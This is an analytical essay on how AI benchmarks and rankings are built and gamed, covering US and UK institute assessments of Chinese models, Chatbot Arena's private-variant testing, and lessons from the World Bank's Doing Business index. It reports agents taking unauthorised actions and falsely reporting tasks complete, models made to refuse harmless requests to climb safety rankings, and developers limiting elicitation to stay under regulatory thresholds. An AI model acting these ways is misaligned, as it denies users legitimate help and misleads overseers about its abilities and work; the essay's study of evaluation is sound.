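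The choice of benchmarks matters more. Without CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the averages would be 84.7 for Opus and 84.1 for V4. Almost all of Opus's lead comes from these three tests, and DeepSeek had not reported results on any of them. According to CAISI, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose make V4 look about as capable as US models released two months earlier.

One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned V4 to well-known tests, or that the tests' questions leaked into its training data. V4's scores on the two software benchmarks are consistent with this, at 74% on the public one and 44% on the private one, PortBench. But GPT-5.4 mini, a US model, fell slightly further, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may instead be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

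### What a buyer learns about cost

CAISI also compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found with similar ability and a similar price per token. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

AISI found a far bigger saving because it compared V4 with a different US model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. AISI's figure would matter to a company that now uses Opus 4.5 for such tasks, but one looking for the cheapest adequate model would care more about CAISI's, since it could buy GPT-5.4 mini instead.

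### The GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI repeated the exercise two months later for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability close to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI released six months before GLM-5.2. On cyber tasks it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% that Opus 4.6 scored in May.

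The fall from eight months to six may reflect changes to CAISI's tests as well as Chinese progress. CAISI added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points. Leaving abstract reasoning out of the simple averages reduces Opus's lead over V4 from 7.7 points to 5.3.

GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on every software, science and mathematics benchmark. But CAISI matched V4 to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, released that December. GLM-5.2's better cyber results explain some of this difference, and the new set of tests may explain some too.

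The assessment also contains findings that don't depend on any ranking. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing working cyber-attacks, and the model refused none of them. An official worried about misuse could act on that finding without knowing how many months apart the two countries' models are.

### Months, points and percentages

Estimates of the gap between countries often differ because they measure different things. CAISI's eight-month figure is the time since a US model first reached V4's level. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long China will need to reach today's US level, and it may be longer or shorter than the backward-looking gap.

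Random error in V4's score would change CAISI's estimate by less than a month. The score's margin of error is 28 points, and the US frontier gained about 200 points on CAISI's scale in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The choice of tests has a larger effect. DeepSeek's own technical paper, quoted by the US think tank CFR, puts V4 about three to six months behind the frontier.

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap covers only cyber skills, and it compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the US. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because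 it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

In 2025 AISI's internal tests showed a gap of six to ten months. AISI wants to know the gap because it is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download an open model with today's most dangerous abilities. For that purpose a cyber-only estimate is more useful than a general one, and it doesn't matter which country the open model comes from.

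Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index. It found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average in early 2026, or 8 points. Points are not straightforward to convert into months. Epoch AI has also found that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so gaining 8 points would take about seven months at that rate. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure is probably shorter because the frontier had recently been rising faster than its long-run trend.

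| Estimate | Which models trail which | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 behind the US frontier | Five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 behind the US frontier | Four domains | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | General index | 4 months on average |
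| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese behind US | General index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 behind the US frontier | Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 behind the US frontier | Epoch AI's index | About 5 months |

The last two rows are for the same model in the same week. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, chooses the weights in its index by hand. The commentator scaling01 calculates that 58% of the weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, and regards the index as a good measure of everyday usefulness but not of general ability. Epoch AI's index accounts for how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models.

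Some analysts give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index had already reported 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, which it called the lowest on record.

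The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 126 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. GPT-4's score is therefore only 20% lower, although GPT-5.5 can do a great deal that GPT-4 could not.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth because US companies had released new models. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the benchmarks it added, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models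 may fall behind*.

Officials use these comparisons in arguments about regulation. After Kimi K3 appeared, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the US could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A supporter of more regulation could have cited the eight-month gap CAISI reported as evidence that the US had time to regulate.

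### When only the scoring rule changes

A ranking can change even if the models, questions and answers all stay the same. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gave twelve models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and scored their answers in two main ways. A strict program looked for a close match with the reference answer. A small language model, unrelated to any of the twelve, judged whether each answer was correct in substance. (It did not judge the yes-or-no questions, which kept their strict scores.)

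The twelve models' rankings under strict scoring and under the judge had a correlation of −0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. This is not statistically significant, since unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 39% of the time. Pall therefore claims only that the rankings show no positive relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro came tenth under strict scoring and first under the judge, and only one model had the same rank in both.

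Under a third rule, an answer passed if either the program or the judge accepted it. A version of DeepSeek's R1 that ranked last under strict scoring tied for first under this rule, because the program had rejected 99 of its answers and the judge accepted 93 of those.

Some of the reshuffling probably happened because the models' scores were so close. The judge's scores for all twelve fell within 7.6 points, so small changes could move a model several places. On 148 questions, every model was right or every model was wrong, so those questions could not separate them. The models also had different limits on answer length. When Pall gave eleven of them the same limit, ten scores moved by up to 4.2 points and one by 10.6.

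The judge makes mistakes too, and Pall doesn't treat either ranking as the true one. A company that feeds answers into software requiring an exact format should use the strict scores, because a badly formatted answer would fail. If its staff will read the answers instead, the company has more reason to use the judge's scores.

CAISI's main result is probably less fragile. GPT-5.5 equalled or beat V4 on all nine benchmarks, and most of these have a single correct answer or a program that checks the work. The order of GLM-5.2 and V4 is much less certain outside cyber. CAISI ran the July mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. This drop is larger than the gap between the two models on any of the three tests.

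### CAISI's defence and its critics

CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. It also gave the models equal token budgets and the same supporting software, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running V4 correctly. It published the score on each benchmark, so outsiders could weight the benchmarks differently.

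The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that CAISI's chart shows the US pulling away while Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in 2025, gave critics some reason for suspicion. It listed adoption, along with performance, cost and security, as an area where DeepSeek trailed US models, though the number of people who use a model is not evidence of what it can do. The V4 report is harder to dismiss as propaganda, because it found the Chinese model cheaper than its closest US equivalent on most tests.

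Both charts could also be right. Suppose that the best Chinese and US models score 40% and 50% on a set of tests, and that their successors score 80% and 90%. The gap is 10 percentage points both times, but the ratio of the US model's odds of success to the Chinese model's rises from 1.5 to 2.25. A chart of percentages would show a steady gap, while one on CAISI's scale would show a widening gap. The two organisations also use different tests and weights, so this may be only part of the explanation.

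Choosing the tests in advance doesn't make the choice neutral. An agency that already knew where Chinese models were weak could commit to tests of those skills before seeing any new results. CAISI also chose to weight the five domains equally, but it gives no evidence that abstract reasoning puzzles matter as much as cyber skills. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private to stop developers from training on it.

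A second institute with its own tests can provide a partial check. On AISI's short cyber tasks, V4 was about level with a model released five months earlier. In the simulated company network, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier, which was not among the best at cyber tasks even when it was released. AISI works closely with CAISI, so it is not a fully independent check, but V4 was also well behind the frontier on its tests.

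## How rankings change what developers do

CAISI keeps PortBench private because a developer that has seen a test can train for it. How much a developer wants to do so depends on what a high score brings. The invented model A scored 90 in cyber, and a company selling it for security work would advertise that score. If the law imposed extra duties on models scoring above 80, the same company would have a reason to report 79. If a table ranked models by how rarely they gave harmful answers, the company could improve its rank by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

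Most of the evidence is about developers who want high scores, and much of it comes from one public leaderboard. Far less is about developers who want to stay under a threshold or look safe.

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the simple item response formula except that each model competes against another model instead of a task:

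p(model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead in points / 400))

A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

Companies use these rankings to market their models, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. It also reports that researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. When the leading models are this close, a few extra points can be valuable to their developers.

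In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined how developers achieved high rankings on Chatbot Arena. They combined datasets covering about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing privately, they also collected about 5,800 match-ups on the site from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model's answers kept naming the same company, they attributed the model to that company, though they acknowledge that some attributions may be wrong.

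"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Arena in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, and that Google tested 10. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models was included. No academic lab tested any private variants. A developer could see how each variant scored, release the one it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

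Meta also tuned a model for the leaderboard, entering a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one people could download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model optimised for human preference, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The public version did much worse when it joined the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

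Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena. They disclose this, and say the study grew out of their experience submitting Cohere's models.

### The luck in picking the best

Suppose a developer enters 20 variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations too high. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.977^20, or about 37%.

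In general, the best of N scores is below some level x only if all N are below it, so

P(best score < x) = P(one score < x)^N

When a developer tests 20 variants, the best score will be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value by luck alone.

Converting this into Arena points requires an estimate of the random error. A vote between two evenly matched models provides 0.25 units of information, the same as a well-matched task in item response theory. If the opponents' scores are already well known, the error after n votes is therefore about 2/√n units of ability, or 347/√n points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, and 6 points after 3,000.

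| Equally good variants | Best score, in standard deviations above the truth | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 points | 12 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues reported much bigger gains from a simulation: about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text. The two figures can't both come from the same spread of scores, since more variants should mean a larger gain.

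*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena, objected that the size of the gain in the simulation came from a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. For the gain from luck alone, LMArena's figure is the more realistic one.

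Singh and colleagues also ran two experiments on the real leaderboard. In the first, they entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena was right that the difference was within normal noise. But four other models ranked between them, which shows how far noise can move a model in the rankings. In the second, they entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and chance is a less convincing explanation for that gap.

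### Finding the best model

LMArena disputed the effects of private testing and also defended the practice. It argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any substantial gain must come from a better model.

How far this is true depends on how much the variants differ in quality. Suppose the true quality of 20 variants and the random error in their scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the best score is about 26 points above the average. Half of this gain is luck and disappears as new votes come in, but users still get a model about 13 points better than if the developer had picked a variant at random.

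A developer that enters several variants of a model has an advantage over a competitor that enters only one. Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies did most of this testing, and inferred that only some developers knew about it. LMArena replied that any developer could enter as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

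The operators also pointed out that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this answer disappointing, because developers can still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. The public could also have learned something from the hidden results about how well each company was doing.

### What Arena has changed

Arena adopted some of the recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* but not the two that would have restricted private testing most.

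| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers receive the results for unreleased models privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Multiple variants allowed, with no stated number |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
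| Show models to voters according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |

Since 18 September 2025, Arena has labelled a model's score "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before releasing it, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until the model collects enough new votes. LMArena had first proposed a weaker rule that applied only when a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel.

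New votes reduce the effect of early luck. If Arena simply pools old and new votes, a model that gained 21 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes will keep only about 5 of those points after another 3,000 votes. But a developer can still advertise the preliminary score on launch day, when interest in the model is probably highest.

Another change addresses the Maverick problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets a developer list a model shortly before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule.

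### Training for the test

A developer can also raise its score by training on the kinds of questions voters ask. Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Training on old questions helps because some are asked again. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

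To see how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with a language model as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

| Arena's share of the training data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
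|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, since the gains did not carry over to MMLU. LMArena objected that a fixed set of questions with an automated judge differs from its live leaderboard. A more favourable interpretation is that a model that answers ArenaHard's prompts better may be more useful to people with similar questions, since the prompts came from real people and MMLU scores fell only slightly. The gain is misleading only if a buyer takes it as evidence of something else, such as competence in medicine.

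The best argument for rankings is that developers work on what a ranking measures, so one that measures something people need will lead to better products. Such a ranking is hard to build. In September 2026 Arena changed its score for how well agents respond to correction, because the old version measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right the first time earned none. The new score gives credit for needing fewer corrections, so developers now have a reason to prevent mistakes as well as fix them.

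Other operators have turned to private questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to held-out tests in its September index "to prevent gaming". In October it went further with a new version that puts 60% of the weight on private tests or hidden answers, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The gap between the strongest open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

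IT之家 attributes the larger gap to developers losing points they had gained by optimising for public questions. That may explain part of it, but the open models may also be worse at agent tasks, to which the new index gives more weight. Either optimisation or weaker ability could likewise explain the difference between V4's results on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported and on those CAISI added.

### A simulated market

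Nobody can change one benchmark in a real market and hold everything else constant, so Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. It has six developers, an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and the other participants react. Language models make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders in some runs, and fixed rules make them in the rest.

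Each developer's model has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus noise. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted sum, but the weights reflect what customers need. The "score-satisfaction gap" is the benchmark score minus satisfaction, counting mainly the customers whose needs resemble what the benchmark measures. A positive gap means the score overstates how well the model satisfies those customers.

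Dave and colleagues compared a market where all 13 benchmarks were public with one where all were private. In the runs with language models, the gap narrowed on 10 benchmarks and widened on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the rule-based runs it narrowed on nine.

The gap between test scores and customer satisfaction could widen because each private test weighted the abilities slightly differently from its public version. Suppose a model's ability is 0.4 in medical knowledge and 0.6 in reasoning, and customer satisfaction is 0.45. On a public test with 65% of its weight on knowledge, the model scores 0.47, so the gap is 0.02. On a private version with only 45% on knowledge, it scores 0.51 and the gap triples to 0.06, although the model is no better. If the two abilities were swapped and satisfaction stayed at 0.45, the score would fall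 from 0.53 to 0.49 and the gap would halve.

Something similar happened with clinical reasoning. The simulated developers had invested more in reasoning than in knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it, and the private clinical test gave reasoning extra weight.

This limits what we can conclude from the result about developers' behaviour. In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and hardly any came from developers investing differently. When the private tests kept the public weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. The simulation also doesn't model leaked questions separately, so it offers little evidence on whether private tests serve their usual purpose of stopping developers from training on the answers.

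The benchmarks on which gaps widened also varied with the setup. With a different set of opening benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. When Dave and colleagues counted only the customers who cared most about safety, the gaps on four of the 13 benchmarks switched from narrowing to widening or the reverse.

### Evaluators paid by developers

Dave and colleagues also simulated an evaluator that earns money from the developers it ranks. Arena is in a similar position. LMArena (2026) said that it sold evaluations to AI labs and businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it worked with. The Next Web reported that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026.

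In the simulation, developers could pay to make up to 10 submissions per round, keep the best score and get early information about what new benchmarks would reward. Dave and colleagues ran this version only twice with language models. The gap between scores and satisfaction widened both times, by 0.011 and 0.008, on a scale where most abilities start between 0.25 and 0.55. Market concentration fell in both runs but rose on average in 30 rule-based runs. Neither effect is statistically established.

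Several choices by Dave and colleagues made a large effect more likely. They removed the usual delay in reporting private results, which they say shows the mechanism at its most extreme. Their formula for how much luck raises the best score among N submissions, √(2 ln N) standard deviations, also overstates the gain when N is small. For 10 submissions it gives 2.15, but the correct average is 1.54.

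The whole simulation is meant as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. No simulated developer needs permission before selling a model, so the simulation leaves out the situation of most interest to a regulator that approves products.

### When a high score brings duties

A developer that faces extra duties above a capability threshold would rather its model score low, and it can lower the score considerably by limiting elicitation. A larger token budget raised the time horizon in the UK institute's cyber tests from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. If duties began at 8 hours, a developer could use the smaller budget and truthfully report a result below the threshold.

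A developer that can repeat a test and choose which result to report can also benefit from chance by reporting the lowest score. The lowest of 20 equally reliable results is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the true value.

There seems to be no documented case of a developer deliberately testing a model badly to avoid a legal duty. The nearest evidence is from Reed and colleagues, who found that three leading developers' reports didn't fully describe their elicitation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a model was weak or had been poorly tested. This shows that a developer could get away with poor elicitation, but not that any of these companies intended to.

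A developer that stops just below a threshold may be complying with the rule rather than evading it. If it leaves hacking material out of the training data and the model really is worse at hacking, the rule has worked. The regulator has to distinguish such a model from one that has the ability but did badly on the test. To do this, it can run the test itself with a large budget and count the highest result instead of the one the developer prefers.

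A regulator can also compare what a company tells it with what the company tells customers. Most developers want high scores for sales, even when they want low ones for compliance. For example, a company that advertises a model's skill at long programming tasks would have to explain why the same model did badly at finding software flaws.

### When the ranking measures safety

AILuminate grades chatbots only on how often they give unsafe answers, so one that refused every request would earn "Excellent" despite being useless. If a chatbot and the reference system both gave unsafe answers 2% of the time, the chatbot would earn "Good". Its developer might halve the chatbot's rate, and raise its grade to "Very Good", by making it refuse anything close to a dangerous subject. The grade would not show how many nurses or chemists had harmless questions refused.

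Under the scoring rule, a developer could make its model refuse more in order to climb a safety ranking, but there seems to be no documented case of this. Commercial pressure discourages it, since customers can switch to a more helpful product. A benchmark can also discourage it by including harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and reporting how many the model refuses.

Safety rankings are becoming more prominent. On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks agents on failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely reporting that a task is complete. A developer could improve its position by making its agent more honest, or by making it stop and ask permission at every step. Arena's other agent rankings measure factors such as user disapproval and repeated attempts, so an agent that asked too often would probably fall in those rankings.

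### When a rival releases first

Comparison can also affect safeguards directly, through clauses in developers' safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards a model needs according to its dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI may adjust them if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

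Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision in 2025. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

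The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, yet they still burden legitimate users. But a second weak model can add a lot of risk. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 99% of attackers and a rival's stop 50%. If the safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries both models has about a 50% chance of getting help. If the first company weakens its safeguards until they stop only 51%, still slightly more than the rival's, the attacker's chance rises to about 75%.

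Staying ahead of the rival is therefore a weak limit by itself, so most of the restraint has to come from the condition about overall risk. Under both frameworks, the company judges whether its own model meets that condition, at a time when it has a commercial reason to relax.

A developer's decisions can also depend on which comparison it uses. Kimi K3 was close to the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's general index but well behind it in the British and American institutes' cyber tests. A US developer that relied on the index might have concluded that a comparable model was about to become freely available, but the cyber results would have given it little reason to weaken its safeguards against hacking.

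## Whether results can be published without becoming a ranking

A government can leave the league table out of its report, but if it names the models and prints their scores, a journalist can make one in a few minutes. Public bodies outside AI have had this problem for decades, and some have tried to drop a ranking but keep publishing the data.

### The Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business report scored about 190 countries on how much their regulations burdened a small or medium-sized company. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, an external review for the Bank, explain how it worked. Lawyers, accountants and officials in each country estimated what an invented company would face if it followed every rule, for example how many days it would need to register. The Bank converted each of 41 measures to a scale from 0 to 100:

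score = 100 × (worst value − country's value) / (worst value − best value)

If registration took 100 days in the worst country and 10 in the best, a country that took 55 days would score 50. The Bank averaged the 41 scores into ten indicators, averaged those into a total and ranked countries by the total.

The formula requires someone to decide which value is best. Fewer days is clearly better, but nobody knows the ideal corporate tax rate. The Bank compromised by giving full marks to any rate below 26.1%, so that countries gained nothing by cutting taxes further.

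In 2013 an independent panel chaired by Trevor Manuel, South Africa's planning minister, told the World Bank to keep its *Doing Business* report but drop the overall ranking (Politi, 2013, *Panel urges World Bank to drop country rankings from 'doing business' report*). Alfaro and colleagues list the main objections from this panel and an earlier internal evaluation. The weights were arbitrary, and readers could not tell whether a better score meant less regulation or better regulation. Many countries had nearly the same score, so a small reform could move a country far up the list. A handful of contributors could also change a country's rank.

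The Bank's managers kept the ranking. They argued that it attracted attention and made more careful discussions with governments possible, and that someone else would produce one if they dropped it. Others outside the Bank also supported keeping it. The Center for Global Development's *The Doing Business Rankings* (2013) argued that policymakers need something simple to get ministers, legislators and the media to agree. The Cato Institute's *Doing Business under Fire* accepted that no objective weights exist but still called the panel's plan a grave mistake.

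The ranking was influential. Alfaro and colleagues cite a draft internal evaluation in which 681 Bank projects, worth $15.5 billion in lending, used Doing Business as a justification or a target. Some governments made useful reforms to climb the list. Others changed minor technicalities, or rejected sound advice from the Bank's own experts because following it would have lowered their score. A higher rank also didn't necessarily make it easier to run a business. Across countries, the Doing Business figures for the time needed to start a company had almost no correlation with what companies told the Bank's surveyors.

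### Seven places for less than a point

In October 2017 the Bank's staff finished a draft that put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. China's score had improved, but the countries near it had improved more. Senior Chinese officials had been complaining about their rank for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its member governments for more capital.

Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers whom the Bank hired to investigate, describe what happened next in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. Aides to the Bank's president asked staff to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. A small group then looked for data points they could defend changing and changed three, which raised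 China's score by nearly one point and returned the country to 78th. Georgieva has said she disagrees "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

Two years later staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it would pass Jordan on the list of countries that had improved most.

A small, defensible change could move a country far up the ranking, since one extra point in the overall score was worth about seven places in China's part of the list. Each of the four components of the tax indicator carried 1/40 of the total weight, so raising one of them by 40 points out of 100 would have added that point.

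Broad groups would have removed this particular reward. If the Bank had sorted 190 countries into five equal groups, those ranked 77th to 114th would have been in the third, and moving from 85th to 78th would have changed nothing. But at 78th, China would have been two places below the second group, perhaps 0.3 points away. Grouping makes most small manipulations pointless but makes those near a boundary more valuable.

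In a report dated 1 September 2021, Alfaro and colleagues again advised the Bank to drop the ranking. Two weeks later, the World Bank (2021) released the investigators' findings and discontinued Doing Business altogether.

### B-READY, a report without ranks

The successor, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024. It has no overall score, according to the World Bank's *More about us*. Each country gets separate scores for ten topics, such as labour and taxation, and for its regulations, its public services and how efficiently the two work in practice. The Bank sorts countries into fifths by each score. It surveys companies about their experience and experts about the law, and publishes all the detailed data with tools for recalculating the results.

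Norman Loayza, who directed the work, told Reuters that the report didn't even use the word "rank". But the Reuters story, *World Bank launches new business climate survey with Hungary, Estonia, Singapore* (Lawder, 2024), had a headline that put those three countries "in top spots".

The second edition covered 101 economies, and governments and newspapers were soon reporting overall ranks for them. The National Agency of Public Registry's *Georgia Maintains a Leading Position in the World Bank's "Business Ready" 2025* (2026) announced that Georgia was fourth in the world. Rewmi's *Climat Des Affaires* reported that Senegal was ninth in Africa and that Rwanda was first with 67.94 points. The Bank publishes no such total for Rwanda, but 67.94 is the simple average of the country's three main scores (72.54, 59.81 and 71.47). Context.ph's *Philippines climbs, reforms power business confidence*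 placed the Philippines 53rd, and the government there wants to reach the top 20%, so the cutoffs between the Bank's groups can evidently become targets too.

Some critics of the old index were also dissatisfied. The International Trade Union Confederation accused the Bank of ranking countries in a way that would erode labour standards, according to Scoop's *B-Ready*.

So the managers who said in 2013 that others would do the ranking were right. Alfaro and colleagues had also expected this, and thought it would be an improvement because the Bank and the governments it deals with would probably take an outsider's ranking less seriously. Nobody can press Bank staff to change an overall rank they don't calculate, but a government could still press them about one of the three main scores. The Bank also separated data collection from its other work and gave whistleblowers more protection, so if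 B-READY avoids another scandal, it will be hard to tell how much dropping the ranking helped.

An AI testing institute that leaves out the total score does little to prevent a ranking, but changes who is responsible for it. This may still be worth doing, because an official who has never endorsed a set of weights doesn't have to defend them and can more easily refuse when a company asks for different ones.

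### California's takeover reports

Under rules that took effect in 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on California's roads had to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often the technology failed or the safety driver had to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles posted the reports and never published a ranking, but journalists ranked the companies by dividing miles by takeovers.

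Three of the 2019 results show what was wrong with the list. The last column gives the calculated range that chance alone would produce if takeovers occur independently and at a steady rate.

| Company | Miles driven | Takeovers | Miles per takeover | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 | 8,300 to 49,200 |
| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 | 11,000 to 16,100 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 | 9,600 to 15,700 |

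Baidu's first place was based on only six takeovers. With six more, which could plausibly have happened, it would have come last of the three. A year earlier its cars had averaged about 206 miles per takeover, and it is hard to believe that they had since become almost 90 times better.

The companies complained mainly about what the number measured. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, argued in an essay called *The Disengagement Myth* that takeover counts are a poor guide to whether a car is ready for commercial service. Waymo made a similar objection the next month. Cruise did much of its testing on crowded San Francisco streets, where drivers had more reasons to take over than they would have had in quiet suburbs. Companies also had to judge which takeovers counted. Taking over early, to be safe, made a company's figure worse, so a company that cared about its place on the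 list had a reason to tell drivers to wait.

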